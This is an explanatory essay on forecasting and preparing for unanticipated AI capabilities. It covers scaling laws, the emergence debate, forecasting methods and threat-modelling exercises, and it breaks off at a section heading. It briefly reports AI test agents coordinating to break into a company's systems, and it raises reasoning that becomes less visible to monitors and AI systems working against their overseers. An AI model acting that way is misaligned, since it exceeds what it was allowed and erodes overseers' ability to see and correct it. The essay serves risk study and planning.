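# Preparing for AI capabilities that cannot yet be anticipated

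## What cannot be foreseen about future AI systems, and why preparation has to start early

Companies that build large AI models usually find out what a new model can do after they have built it. Only a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, make frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Sometimes a frontier model has an unanticipated capability, meaning that it can do something its developer had not listed, had not tested for, or had expected much later. Preparing for such a capability is hard because planners have to choose tests, rules and defences without being able to name what they are for.

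On 26 April 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) that as AI advances, "its emergent behaviors will become increasingly difficult to predict". Emergent behaviours are those that arise from training without anyone having designed them. In an interview with the news site Axios on 2 September (Allen, 2026, *Axios interview*), Altman said that models were becoming superhuman in many respects and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

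In October, Altman said at Stanford's Graduate School of Business that he no longer believed people could simply patch all the security bugs that AI models find (Dellinger, 2026, *Sam Altman*). The News' *Sam Altman says AI is finding ‘Insane’ hardware-level bugs we never expected* gives a fuller version of his remarks, spliced together with ellipses. In it, he says that models can find bugs "outside of the normal threat model of what we think a hacker can do", down to the level of the hardware. A threat model is the set of things that defenders assume an attacker can do. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI May Find Hardware Bugs, and Patching May Not Suffice* (2026) places the remark at Stanford and softens it to something models could do, but the quoted words are about models that already exist.

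The April statement is about what AI systems tend to do, and the October one is about what they are able to do. A developer can be right about a system's abilities and still be badly wrong about how it tends to behave. None of the statements includes a measurement. Altman also has an interest in the matter. The News mentions critics who think that talk of AI as too powerful to contain shifts responsibility away from the company that built it, and Dellinger notes that Altman's remedy for AI-found bugs is more AI, which OpenAI sells. Nor is Altman consistently gloomy, since he also said in the Axios interview that everything had gone "quite well so far". Still, the core of the claim follows from how developers make these models, so it doesn't depend on his word.

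### Why developers discover abilities afterwards

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out more or less random. During training, a program feeds in a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. Researchers track progress with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

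After that, the developer trains the model on narrower material. Some of it is examples of good answers. Much of the rest is tasks for reinforcement learning, such as solving a maths problem or writing a program that has to pass a set of checks. The model attempts each task, and the training program strengthens whatever led to a high score.

Developers choose the training data, the size of the model and the scoring rule, but they do not specify the model's abilities. Training produces whatever internal procedures reduce the error. GPT-2, which OpenAI built in 2019, is an early and well-documented example. Radford and colleagues had filtered non-English pages out of its training text, and they later found only about 10 megabytes of French in some 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, poorly by the standards of the day but well enough to surprise its developers.

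Researchers can't yet reliably tell what a model can do by inspecting its weights, because they can interpret only parts of what the weights do. So developers run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An evaluation measures what its designers thought to test. The result also depends on elicitation, the effort to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools or extra training. A low score can mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers didn't try hard enough to elicit it.

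Developers can foresee some new abilities, though, because they train for them. In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, asked Altman whether reinforcement learning on hacking tasks had been a mistake. Collison said models were getting very good at hacking, "but not just totally emergently", and Altman granted that the objection had some merit. A developer that trains a model to break into computers should expect it to learn how. But the developer can't tell from the training plan how good the model will get or what else it will learn.

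### Four kinds of surprise

Unanticipated capabilities reach people by different routes, and a precaution that works on one route can be useless on another.

Some abilities appeared that nobody had listed in advance. If Altman's account is right, the hardware-level flaws are an example, because he was describing attacks outside the threat model, which is such a list. The example is thin, since he named no particular flaw in the remarks that the press printed. Still, it shows that someone has to think of an ability before anyone can write a test for it, so adding more tests of the familiar kind won't help much.

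Every developer expects certain other abilities, such as mathematics, but they arrive early. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, its models "couldn't solve grade school math", Altman said at an Oracle conference in October 2026, and by his account they are now solving some of the hardest open problems. He named the pace of change as one of his biggest surprises of the year, according to Business Standard's *Altman urges firms to prioritise AI security over productivity gains*. Developers had been testing for mathematics all along but misjudged when the ability would arrive. Researchers often express this sort of progress as a time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. When an ability arrives early, the horizon lengthens faster than the plan assumed.

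A third source of unforeseen capabilities is the tools a model can use and the other agents it can work with. A model that can do little harm in a chat window may be able to do a good deal of harm with a web browser, a place to run code, or several hundred copies of itself. Altman told Fortune that he was surprised when OpenAI's test agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, in July 2026. Mint reports that the agents had discovered one another and coordinated. Even thorough testing of a single agent would not have measured what the group could do.

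Outsiders sometimes discover an ability that the developer missed. In 2022 Kojima and colleagues, researchers at the University of Tokyo and Google, added the words "Let's think step by step" before the answers of a model that OpenAI was already selling. Its accuracy on one set of arithmetic word problems rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, with no change to the model itself. This ability was harmless, but outsiders can discover a harmful one the same way, and the developer then learns of it at the same time as everyone else or later.

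These routes overlap. Finding software flaws is a listed ability, a trained one, and one that gets much stronger when many agents work together. How soon anybody notices a new ability depends partly on monitorability, which is how well people can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and actions. Developers now learn much of this from the reasoning that models write out as they work. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that this written reasoning may become less informative as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down. If he is right, developers will see less of what their models are doing as the models become more capable.

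### The timing problem

Technology policy researchers know a version of this difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can change its course easily, but nobody yet knows which effects will need correcting. By the time the effects are clear, industries, habits and investments have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

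The second half of the dilemma has already begun to apply to AI. Altman told Collison that Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool, had gone down inside the company one day. Collison joked that everyone had forgotten how to code. "Not all the way," Altman answered, but the outage had made people wonder what would happen if they couldn't code. One anecdote proves little, and OpenAI is presumably an extreme case, but this is what the early stage of dependence looks like. Publishing a model's weights creates a harder form of lock-in, with no parallel in Collingridge's day, because anyone can then copy, run and alter them, and nobody can later recall them.

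The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes a related problem that it calls the evidence dilemma. In its January 2025 edition, Bengio and about a hundred other experts pointed out that AI can advance in leaps, so policymakers have to weigh risks before much evidence about them exists. Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and for some harms it may then be too late to do anything. Collingridge worried about dependence that builds up over decades, whereas the evidence dilemma arises even where nobody depends on the technology yet, because the first solid proof of a dangerous ability may be the damage it does.

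Whether preparation can wait for evidence depends on two lengths of time. The warning time runs from the first good evidence of a capability to the first serious harm from it. The lead time runs from the decision to respond to the moment when the response works. Waiting is a sound policy as long as the lead time is shorter than the warning time. Some responses have a very short lead time; a company can decide in an afternoon not to release a model. Others, such as new legislation, trained inspectors or rewritten software, can take years. Nobody knows the warning time for an unanticipated capability in advance, and it may be zero if an attacker discovers the capability first.

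This can go wrong even when the ability is no secret, as it did in October 2026 with PHP, a programming language that runs behind most websites. A coalition of researchers and security firms led by OpenAI used AI agents to examine PHP and found serious flaws. On 21 October the FBI's cyber division warned that attackers could use the flaws to run their own code on other people's machines, and advised owners who couldn't update at once to take their sites offline. According to Business Standard, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare reported "millions" of attempts to exploit the flaws within hours of the announcement.

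Almost everyone in the field had been warned. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had announced its Claude Mythos model and withheld it from the public because of what it could do to computer security. Altman said at Stanford that organisations patched some bugs then, but that most of their leaders "somewhat moved on" afterwards. Another reason, he told Collison, was that people had known for a while that models were good at finding flaws but "hadn't really used them to go look at everything out there". They had correctly identified the ability and had months to prepare, but they spent that time fixing bugs that models had already found, even though the models were going to keep improving.

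Collison thought the lasting fix was to change how software is built, which is harder than repairing it piece by piece, and Altman agreed. He expects AI to make this feasible. It may, but rebuilding on that scale will take a long time even with AI's help, and anyone who starts after the next warning will probably still be working on it when the model after that comes out.

OpenAI said that AI appeared to have found the PHP flaws before any attacker did. If so, defenders used a new ability first, and the late start did less harm than it might have. But that depended on the defenders having the better models and choosing to look at PHP when they did, and a plan shouldn't count on either.

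### What can be said for waiting

Starting early has drawbacks, and the people who point them out are often right. One drawback is that early rules may address the wrong danger. Collingridge himself described a British Royal Commission in the first years of the motor car that considered dust from untarred roads the car's most serious problem. A law against dust would have done nothing about crashes or exhaust fumes, and it might well have made people feel that they had dealt with the car's dangers.

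OpenAI has its own example in GPT-2. It announced the model in February 2019 but held back the full version out of concern about malicious uses, then published the complete weights that November. In *Our principles*, Altman calls this "a misplaced worry". He is surely right about the outcome, since no disaster followed and GPT-2 was far less capable than the models that came later.

OpenAI's caution still looks like a reasonable bet, though it turned out to be unnecessary, as most reasonable precautions do. In February 2019 the company didn't know what people would do with the weights and couldn't have taken them back once they were out, and waiting delayed the release by nine months. The better objection to such episodes is that false alarms use up people's attention. Altman's complaint about Mythos was that organisations stopped listening too soon. Earlier warnings that came to nothing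 probably contributed to that, though nobody has shown this.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes a more ambitious argument for learning as one goes. OpenAI used to picture human-level AI arriving in a single sudden jump. If that were true, the only way to learn anything useful would be to treat today's weak systems as though they were already dangerous, and the company attributes its handling of GPT-2 to that belief. It now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. In that case, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the present one in real use. This is the idea behind iterative deployment, the practice of releasing successively stronger systems and learning from each before releasing the next. On this view, holding a model back has a downside for safety, because society loses its chance to practise on a weak system.

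The argument depends heavily on whether the lessons of one model carry over to the next. They mostly should when the steps are small. But OpenAI describes insights from earlier models as useful but "not definitive" for later ones, and in the Fortune interview Altman pointed to faster improvement between successive models, which makes each step larger. The argument also assumes that people can survive and correct the mistakes made along the way. Fake reviews written by GPT-2 would have met that condition, but a release that helped somebody make a new pathogen would not. Altman himself gives the creation of a new pathogen as an example of a danger that no single laboratory can handle.

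Delay also means forgoing benefits. Altman compares the present to the Industrial Revolution, when many people wanted the machines stopped, and says that he would not go back to the world before it. Mint reports that Donald Trump has opposed mandatory guardrails, arguing that they could weaken the United States against China. These are serious arguments against halting development, but much weaker ones against writing a plan, running a wider set of tests or repairing old software, which can all be done while development continues.

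OpenAI has done more than any other company to promote learning through release, yet it writes in its account of its approach to safety that the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialised. *Our principles* commits the company to caution while a danger is uncertain and to loosening restrictions as evidence comes in. In November 2026, according to Business Today, Altman said it "would be very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four.

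Collingridge's answer to his own dilemma was to stop relying on foresight. Since decisions made in ignorance will often be wrong, he argued, people should prefer those whose errors they can detect quickly and undo easily. This approach suits unanticipated capabilities fairly well because it favours preparation that remains useful when the forecast is wrong. Under it, an early start matters mainly for things with long lead times. A team that can test a new model within days, or a signed agreement about who telephones whom when something goes wrong, is better preparation than a detailed rule about one imagined misuse.

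The work begins with forecasting what the next model will be able to do. Once the model exists, testers look for abilities the forecast missed by exploring it without a fixed list, which is called open-ended testing. To allow for what they still miss, they keep a safety margin between the model's measured score and a capability threshold, the stated level of ability at which specified safeguards become due. The margin covers error and any growth in ability before the next test. Developers also write if-then commitments in advance, which state what they will do if a model reaches a given capability. They try to agree on these commitments with rivals and governments, which is the subject of an OpenAI proposal of 30 November 2026. They release the model in stages and watch what happens. Meanwhile, governments, companies and others build resilience, which is society's ability to absorb and recover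 from harm whatever its exact cause.

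## Forecasting what the next model will be able to do

Before training a new model, a developer can forecast very accurately how well it will predict text, but nobody has an equally good way to work out from that forecast what the model will be able to do.

### Scaling laws and what they leave out

Training reduces a prediction error called the loss. To calculate it, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each correct token (a word or fragment of a word) and average the results over the whole text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4 and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.7. Both measures depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, which makes it harder to use them to compare models from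 different companies.

The loss falls smoothly as developers use more compute, meaning more arithmetic operations during training. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the relationship is close to a power law, in which multiplying the compute by a given factor always cuts the loss by the same proportion. Their exponent was about 0.05. At that rate, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and getting from 2.0 to 1.9 takes a little under three times the compute. Researchers call a relationship of this kind a scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a version in 2022 that separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

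loss = a/N^α + b/D^β + c

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and c is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. A developer trains a series of small models, finds the constants that best fit their losses, and uses them to predict the loss of the big model it is planning.

Developers can accurately predict a large model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, from much smaller training runs. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes how the company predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems. So developers can sometimes forecast a specific ability too, at least where small models already solve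 some of the problems. OpenAI acknowledged in the same report that other abilities remained hard to predict.

Specific capabilities are hard to predict from the loss because it is an average over all the text, and any one task is a tiny part of that. If one token in 100,000 were a digit that completes a sum, a model that learned to add would cut its loss on those tokens from 2.3, the loss from guessing among the ten digits, to near zero. Its overall loss would fall by only about 0.00002, too little to notice on the loss curve. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where the average for a season is much easier to predict than any single day.

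### Do abilities really appear suddenly?

Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic thought that some abilities arrive abruptly even while the loss falls smoothly. One of their examples was three-digit addition in GPT-3, which OpenAI built in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion weights were correct less than 1% of the time, the version with 13 billion was correct 8% of the time, and the one with 175 billion 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights did little better than guessing, while the version with 280 billion scored 60%.

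In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called such abilities emergent, which they defined as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. They collected dozens of examples from several companies' models and concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models.

A year later three researchers at Stanford suggested that the suddenness came from the way people mark the answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, considered a task that takes several steps and earns credit only if every step is right. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets all L of them right with probability p^L. For a task of 30 steps this gives:

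| Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 30 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 99% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 97% |

On a task with 30 independent steps that must all succeed, a model that improves from 80% to 90% on each step appears to make little progress, because its success rate on the whole task rises only from about 0.1% to 4%. When it improves from 90% to 99% on each step, that success rate rises to 74%.

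Schaeffer and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they scored the same answers by counting the wrong digits in each one, the sudden jump became a smooth improvement with model size. When they went back to all-or-nothing marking and added many more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules that give no partial credit.

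Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, went too far when it suggested in its account of the work that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed". The arithmetic explains how steady progress can look like a jump, and it is a good reason for testers to measure the steps. But a company whose network is under attack by an AI agent is affected only by whether the whole attack works, and in the table the success rate rises from about one attempt in 24 to three in four. To predict that rise, somebody would have had to know that the attack takes about 30 steps, measure the model's accuracy on each of them and work out how fast it was improving. The steps also aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. A model that can notice its own mistakes may recover from a wrong step, and then the simple formula underestimates its chance of success.

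Wei and colleagues had already found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks was improving in small models whose accuracy was still flat. They noted that this did not help them predict the model size at which accuracy would rise sharply.

Some jumps also remain when the measure is changed. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored models on MMLU and a test of common sense by the probability they gave to the right answer. Even with this continuous measure, they found a flat stretch followed by a sharp rise. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, proposes four sensible checks for anyone who thinks they have found a sudden ability: changing the measure, separating the easy questions from the hard ones, varying the prompt and looking for a new mechanism inside the model. A claim that passes all four is much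 stronger than one based on a single graph.

For planning, though, the shape of the curve matters less than whether anyone can predict it, and a smooth measure can still be unpredictable. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, which traced how a multiple-choice score is calculated from the model's probabilities. Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 2% and the best wrong option 1%, with the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives the right option 4% and the wrong one 5%. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the score has fallen from one to zero. A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers as well.

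Performance tracks compute much less closely when the measure takes wrong answers into account. On a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. When the right answer was compared with the available wrong ones, that was true of only 40%. Switching to the Brier score, a continuous measure that had made jumps in performance disappear in the 2023 work, restored almost none of the correlation.

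### Methods for predicting a particular ability

Researchers have tried several ways around this. The simplest is to plot test scores against loss instead of compute, which helps because some developers get much more out of the same compute than others. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a 2024 finding by Du and colleagues that abilities on certain tasks appear when a model's loss "falls below a specific threshold", whether or not the measure is continuous. A developer can find such a threshold by saving copies of a model at intervals during training, testing each copy, and noting the loss at which scores rise above chance. The developer can then use the scaling law to work out how much compute another model would need to reach the same loss. Somebody must already have a model beyond the threshold, so the method is much more useful to a company following a rival than to the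 company in front.

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found a way to forecast performance without training any models. They collected the scores of 77 publicly available models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical technique for summarising many related measurements, to reduce each model's scores to three numbers. These accounted for about 97% of the variation between models, and the first, a sort of general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. Next they fitted an S-shaped curve from the three numbers to the score on the task they wanted to predict, using only the 47 weaker models, and used the curve to predict the scores of the 30 stronger ones.

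Ruan and colleagues' forecasting method did well on four tasks from Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With only five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but continuous improvement looks like a sudden jump. With dozens of models, the continuous improvement is visible, and Ruan and colleagues could often predict where scores would rise from models that scored only slightly above chance. They published their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The predictions held up, which is stronger evidence for the method than a good fit to old data.

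Their results for agents, meaning models that take a series of actions with tools, rest on less evidence. They predicted GPT-4's score from weaker models on two collections of agent tasks, but they tested the predictions on only GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one collection and only GPT-4 for the other. The method also needs at least a few models that have begun to succeed at the tasks.

Snell and colleagues tackled the harder case, in which every existing model is still guessing. Finetuning is a short extra round of training on examples of one task, and they noticed that it makes an ability appear earlier, in weaker models. More examples make it appear earlier still. Their procedure was as follows:

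1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, all of which fail at the task when someone simply asks them to do it.
2. Finetune each copy several times, with different amounts of data, going down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which scores start to rise above chance.
4. Fit a curve to show how that loss changes with the amount of data (they used a power of the logarithm of the number of examples).
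5. Extend the curve down to the handful of examples that fit in an ordinary prompt. The result is the loss at which a future model should manage the task without finetuning.

They tried this on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and the prediction came within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. In some cases they used models trained with only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute behind frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year, so a factor of four gives roughly a year's warning. Many of the benchmark predictions were off by less than 0.1, but an error that large could use up most of the warning. In the earlier example, lowering the loss from 2.0 to 1.9 took nearly three times the compute.

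Using this method to forecast dangerous abilities would create some of the danger being forecast. To predict when models will be able to help design a pathogen, for example, a developer would have to train a model on a few hundred good examples of that work. That might be justified inside a secure laboratory.

Some researchers look for warning signs during training instead. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes an experiment by Olsson and colleagues on 34 models. After 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Small circuits that detect and continue repeated patterns formed at the same time. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports similar abrupt changes,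 visible at the same moment on several continuous measures. A developer who knew which circuits to watch for could notice an ability as it formed, before running any test. But both experiments concern basic skills, the second in small models, and nobody has shown that a dangerous ability in a frontier model has such a recognisable precursor.

Developers might also ask an AI system for the forecast. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models about scientific advances that came after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4 chose the right technical approach from a list of four 79% of the time. It was right about whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, but always answering no would have scored 57%. On average, all six models predicted that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4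 by nine and a half months. The questions covered science in general, and newer models may do better, but for now developers shouldn't expect accurate dates from AI models.

All the methods that rely on loss are also becoming less complete. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. The loss at the end of initial training doesn't measure the effect of either. Two models with identical losses can differ greatly in ability after one has had months of reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

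A developer preparing for its next model can still benefit from combining these methods. It would choose a task it is worried about, break it into steps and give partial credit for each. It would test its older models as well as the current one, with enough attempts to detect rare successes. If a model succeeds once in a thousand tries, testers need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and a test of 100 attempts will usually give a score of zero. The developer would then make the prediction in two different ways and write down a range with a date, along with the tools and further training the forecast assumes. Once the model is finished, the developer would compare the result with the forecast. Few companies publish such comparisons, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how good their forecasts are.

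### How past forecasts have done

The Forecasting Research Institute has some of the best public evidence on how well people predict AI progress. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants included AI specialists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting other events). Participants predicted when an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median specialist expected 2030 and the median superforecaster 2035. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by then, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

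People on the Institute's newer panel seem to be making the same mistake. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) concluded from recent benchmark results that the panel's median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Superforecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust cautiously. This works well in politics but may work badly for a quantity that grows by a constant multiple every year.

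Researchers can also be wrong about what limits a model. GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers at OpenAI suspected that its design or training objective was the cause, and suggested building a different kind of model. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

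The sharpest recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, every one of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026. According to the Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the best score by a frontier model at about that time was 0.5%. The Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the test's release.

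A score of 0.5% gave a forecaster almost nothing to extrapolate from. Models could have been years away from solving the puzzles, but they turned out to be months away. Developers may also have worked specifically on this kind of puzzle once the test was public, which no scaling law would have included. The 62.7% score comes from the Foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so it's the right one to compare with the earlier scores. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used features that OpenAI had designed for managing what the model keeps in its context. A forecast of "the score on ARC-AGI-3 in September" could have been off by 37 points because it didn't specify the harness.

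Forecasts have also been too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later the share at Anthropic was a little over 80%, according to the company's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and most firms are presumably well behind. Amodei was right about the direction, but his date was too early even though he had better information than almost anyone.

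It's hard to say whether forecasters more often expect abilities too early or too late, because journalists report the abilities that arrive early but not the ones that fail to arrive on time. On recent benchmarks with a clear score, experts have mostly expected slower progress than occurred, and Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, treat this as the usual pattern. Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They consider it plausible that progress between now and 2030 slows down, continues at its present rate or accelerates dramatically. Planners would do best to prepare for abilities to arrive at the early end of that range, because a defence that is ready too soon wastes some money, while one that is ready too late may be of no use.

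### A forecast needs a named task

All of these forecasts, good and bad, were about a task that somebody had already thought of and knew how to score. *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering* (2024) makes this part of its definition of emergence, which it treats as a property of a model, task, measure and prompt together. Changing any of the four can change the curve. Kojima and colleagues changed only the prompt, and a forecast based on the old prompt would have been wrong by 61 percentage points.

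Ruan and colleagues, like Snell and colleagues, mostly tested their methods on tasks that larger models could already do, because they needed a known answer to check against. That is the right way to test a method, but it means that other people had already noticed the ability. Ganguli and colleagues warned that even after training, a developer may be unaware of most of what a model can do until somebody happens to give it the right input. Their example was AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3. Players found that with the right input they could discuss any subject with it, so a product built for one purpose gave them access to nearly everything GPT-3 could do.

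More compute or a better curve won't help forecasters predict an ability they aren't tracking. To predict the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a forecaster would have needed a test of how well several hundred agents can find one another and attack a company together, along with scores on that test from a series of older models.

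## Searching for abilities and harms that nobody has listed

People can look for abilities that no forecast covers by imagining what a future model might do, or by exploring an existing model without deciding in advance what to look for. Imagining can start years before the model exists, which leaves more time to prepare, while exploring finds things that a model actually does.

### Imagining what could go wrong

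Threat modelling usually starts from a disaster and works backwards. Analysts ask who could cause it, list the steps involved, and mark those where an AI model would help, which gives them abilities worth testing. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found concrete scenarios of this kind only in Meta's and xAI's. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system takes over a well-defended company network entirely by itself, perhaps for a ransom, although the network has every software update installed and requires a second login check. Meta gives examples of the abilities the system would need.

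This method can reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test, but only if it contributes to a disaster that somebody has already imagined. Role-playing exercises depend less on the organisers' ideas, because participants who want to win will try moves that the organisers didn't foresee. In a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation, teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, and using a language model made little difference to their plans. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) ask in *Dark Speculation* whether the same teams would later have thought of a deadlier weapon or a different use for the model. The result applies only to the models of that time.

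Horizon scanning is the routine reading of research papers, hacker forums and incident reports for early signs of change. Somebody scanning new AI papers in 2022 could have learned of Kojima and colleagues' "step by step" prompt almost as soon as it came out. But other people had already discovered the ability by then, so scanning mainly shortens the delay before a developer hears about it.

People also tend to imagine things that resemble what has already happened. Carpenter and colleagues use Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. They propose routinely inventing disasters and having someone else estimate how much each would cost.

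### Putting numbers on invented disasters

Their method, dark speculation, copies an exercise from American terrorism insurance. The law requires insurers to estimate what they would lose in attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the south-west. The insurers estimate the damage to property, the loss of business and the cost of workers' compensation claims.

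Carpenter and colleagues want to do the same for AI, over and over:

1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government body, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. It sends the story to a group of underwriters, who estimate how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters revise their estimates for any real events that occur.
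4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

Each story is a chain of events, with actors, actions and circumstances. In one example, a terrorist gets a list of cheap toxic compounds from an AI model that designs molecules, makes a nerve agent in a borrowed laboratory, and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars during the morning rush. A useful story has at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster. In this one, the request to the model could trigger a search of laboratories and a warning to passengers.

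The arithmetic behind the method is simple. The expected loss per year from one kind of event is its frequency multiplied by its average cost. Suppose underwriters think that an event would happen once in 200 years and cost $40 billion. It then adds $200 million a year to the total risk. Analysts who didn't take part in the exercise might have thought of the event anyway, with some probability π, so on average they underestimate the risk by

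(1 − π) × frequency × average cost

If π is one in four, they miss $150 million a year from this event alone and something on every other event the exercise covers.

This is a weaker case for the method than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues measure the analysts' error against the exercise's own total, and anyone who leaves out a positive number will get a smaller total. Whether the larger total is closer to the truth depends on the underwriters' cost estimates. The model allows for errors in those estimates but assumes that they average out to zero, which nobody can check until a catastrophe happens.

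The insurance exercise is also a precedent only for estimating the size of a loss, not its frequency. Insurers were asked what they would lose if the bomb went off, and they know what the buildings on that street are worth. For a nerve agent made with AI, underwriters would also need to estimate how often such attacks happen, and they would have little to base that on. The detail in the story makes this harder, because the chance of that exact attack, on those trains, on that morning, is practically zero. Underwriters therefore have to estimate the frequency of similar attacks, and their answers could easily differ by a factor of a hundred depending on what they count as similar.

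Carpenter and colleagues insist on keeping the writers and the underwriters separate so that the underwriters can dismiss a lurid story. This works if the underwriters are calmer than the writers, but if they share the writers' alarm, a single scenario could push the total past the level at which a regulator would halt the use of AI. The risk is greatest in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute a bad one.

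Carpenter and colleagues make other assumptions that simplify the mathematics but are probably false, and they acknowledge most of them. They model catastrophes as arriving independently, but real attacks often come in bursts after somebody finds a new weakness. People writing the stories will favour dramatic disasters and ones they understand. Publishing the stories could help criminals, and could reveal the overseers' preparations to an AI system working against them, so some stories would have to stay private. People who have imagined a hundred disasters may also believe they have covered everything.

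Carpenter and colleagues report no trial of the method and suggest that trying it is the best way to find out whether it's worthless. For now, its most useful product is probably the list of abilities to test and points where somebody could intervene. The figures might still help a developer decide which of fifty scenarios to test first, as long as the same underwriters assess all fifty and make similar mistakes on each.

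### Exploring a model without a list

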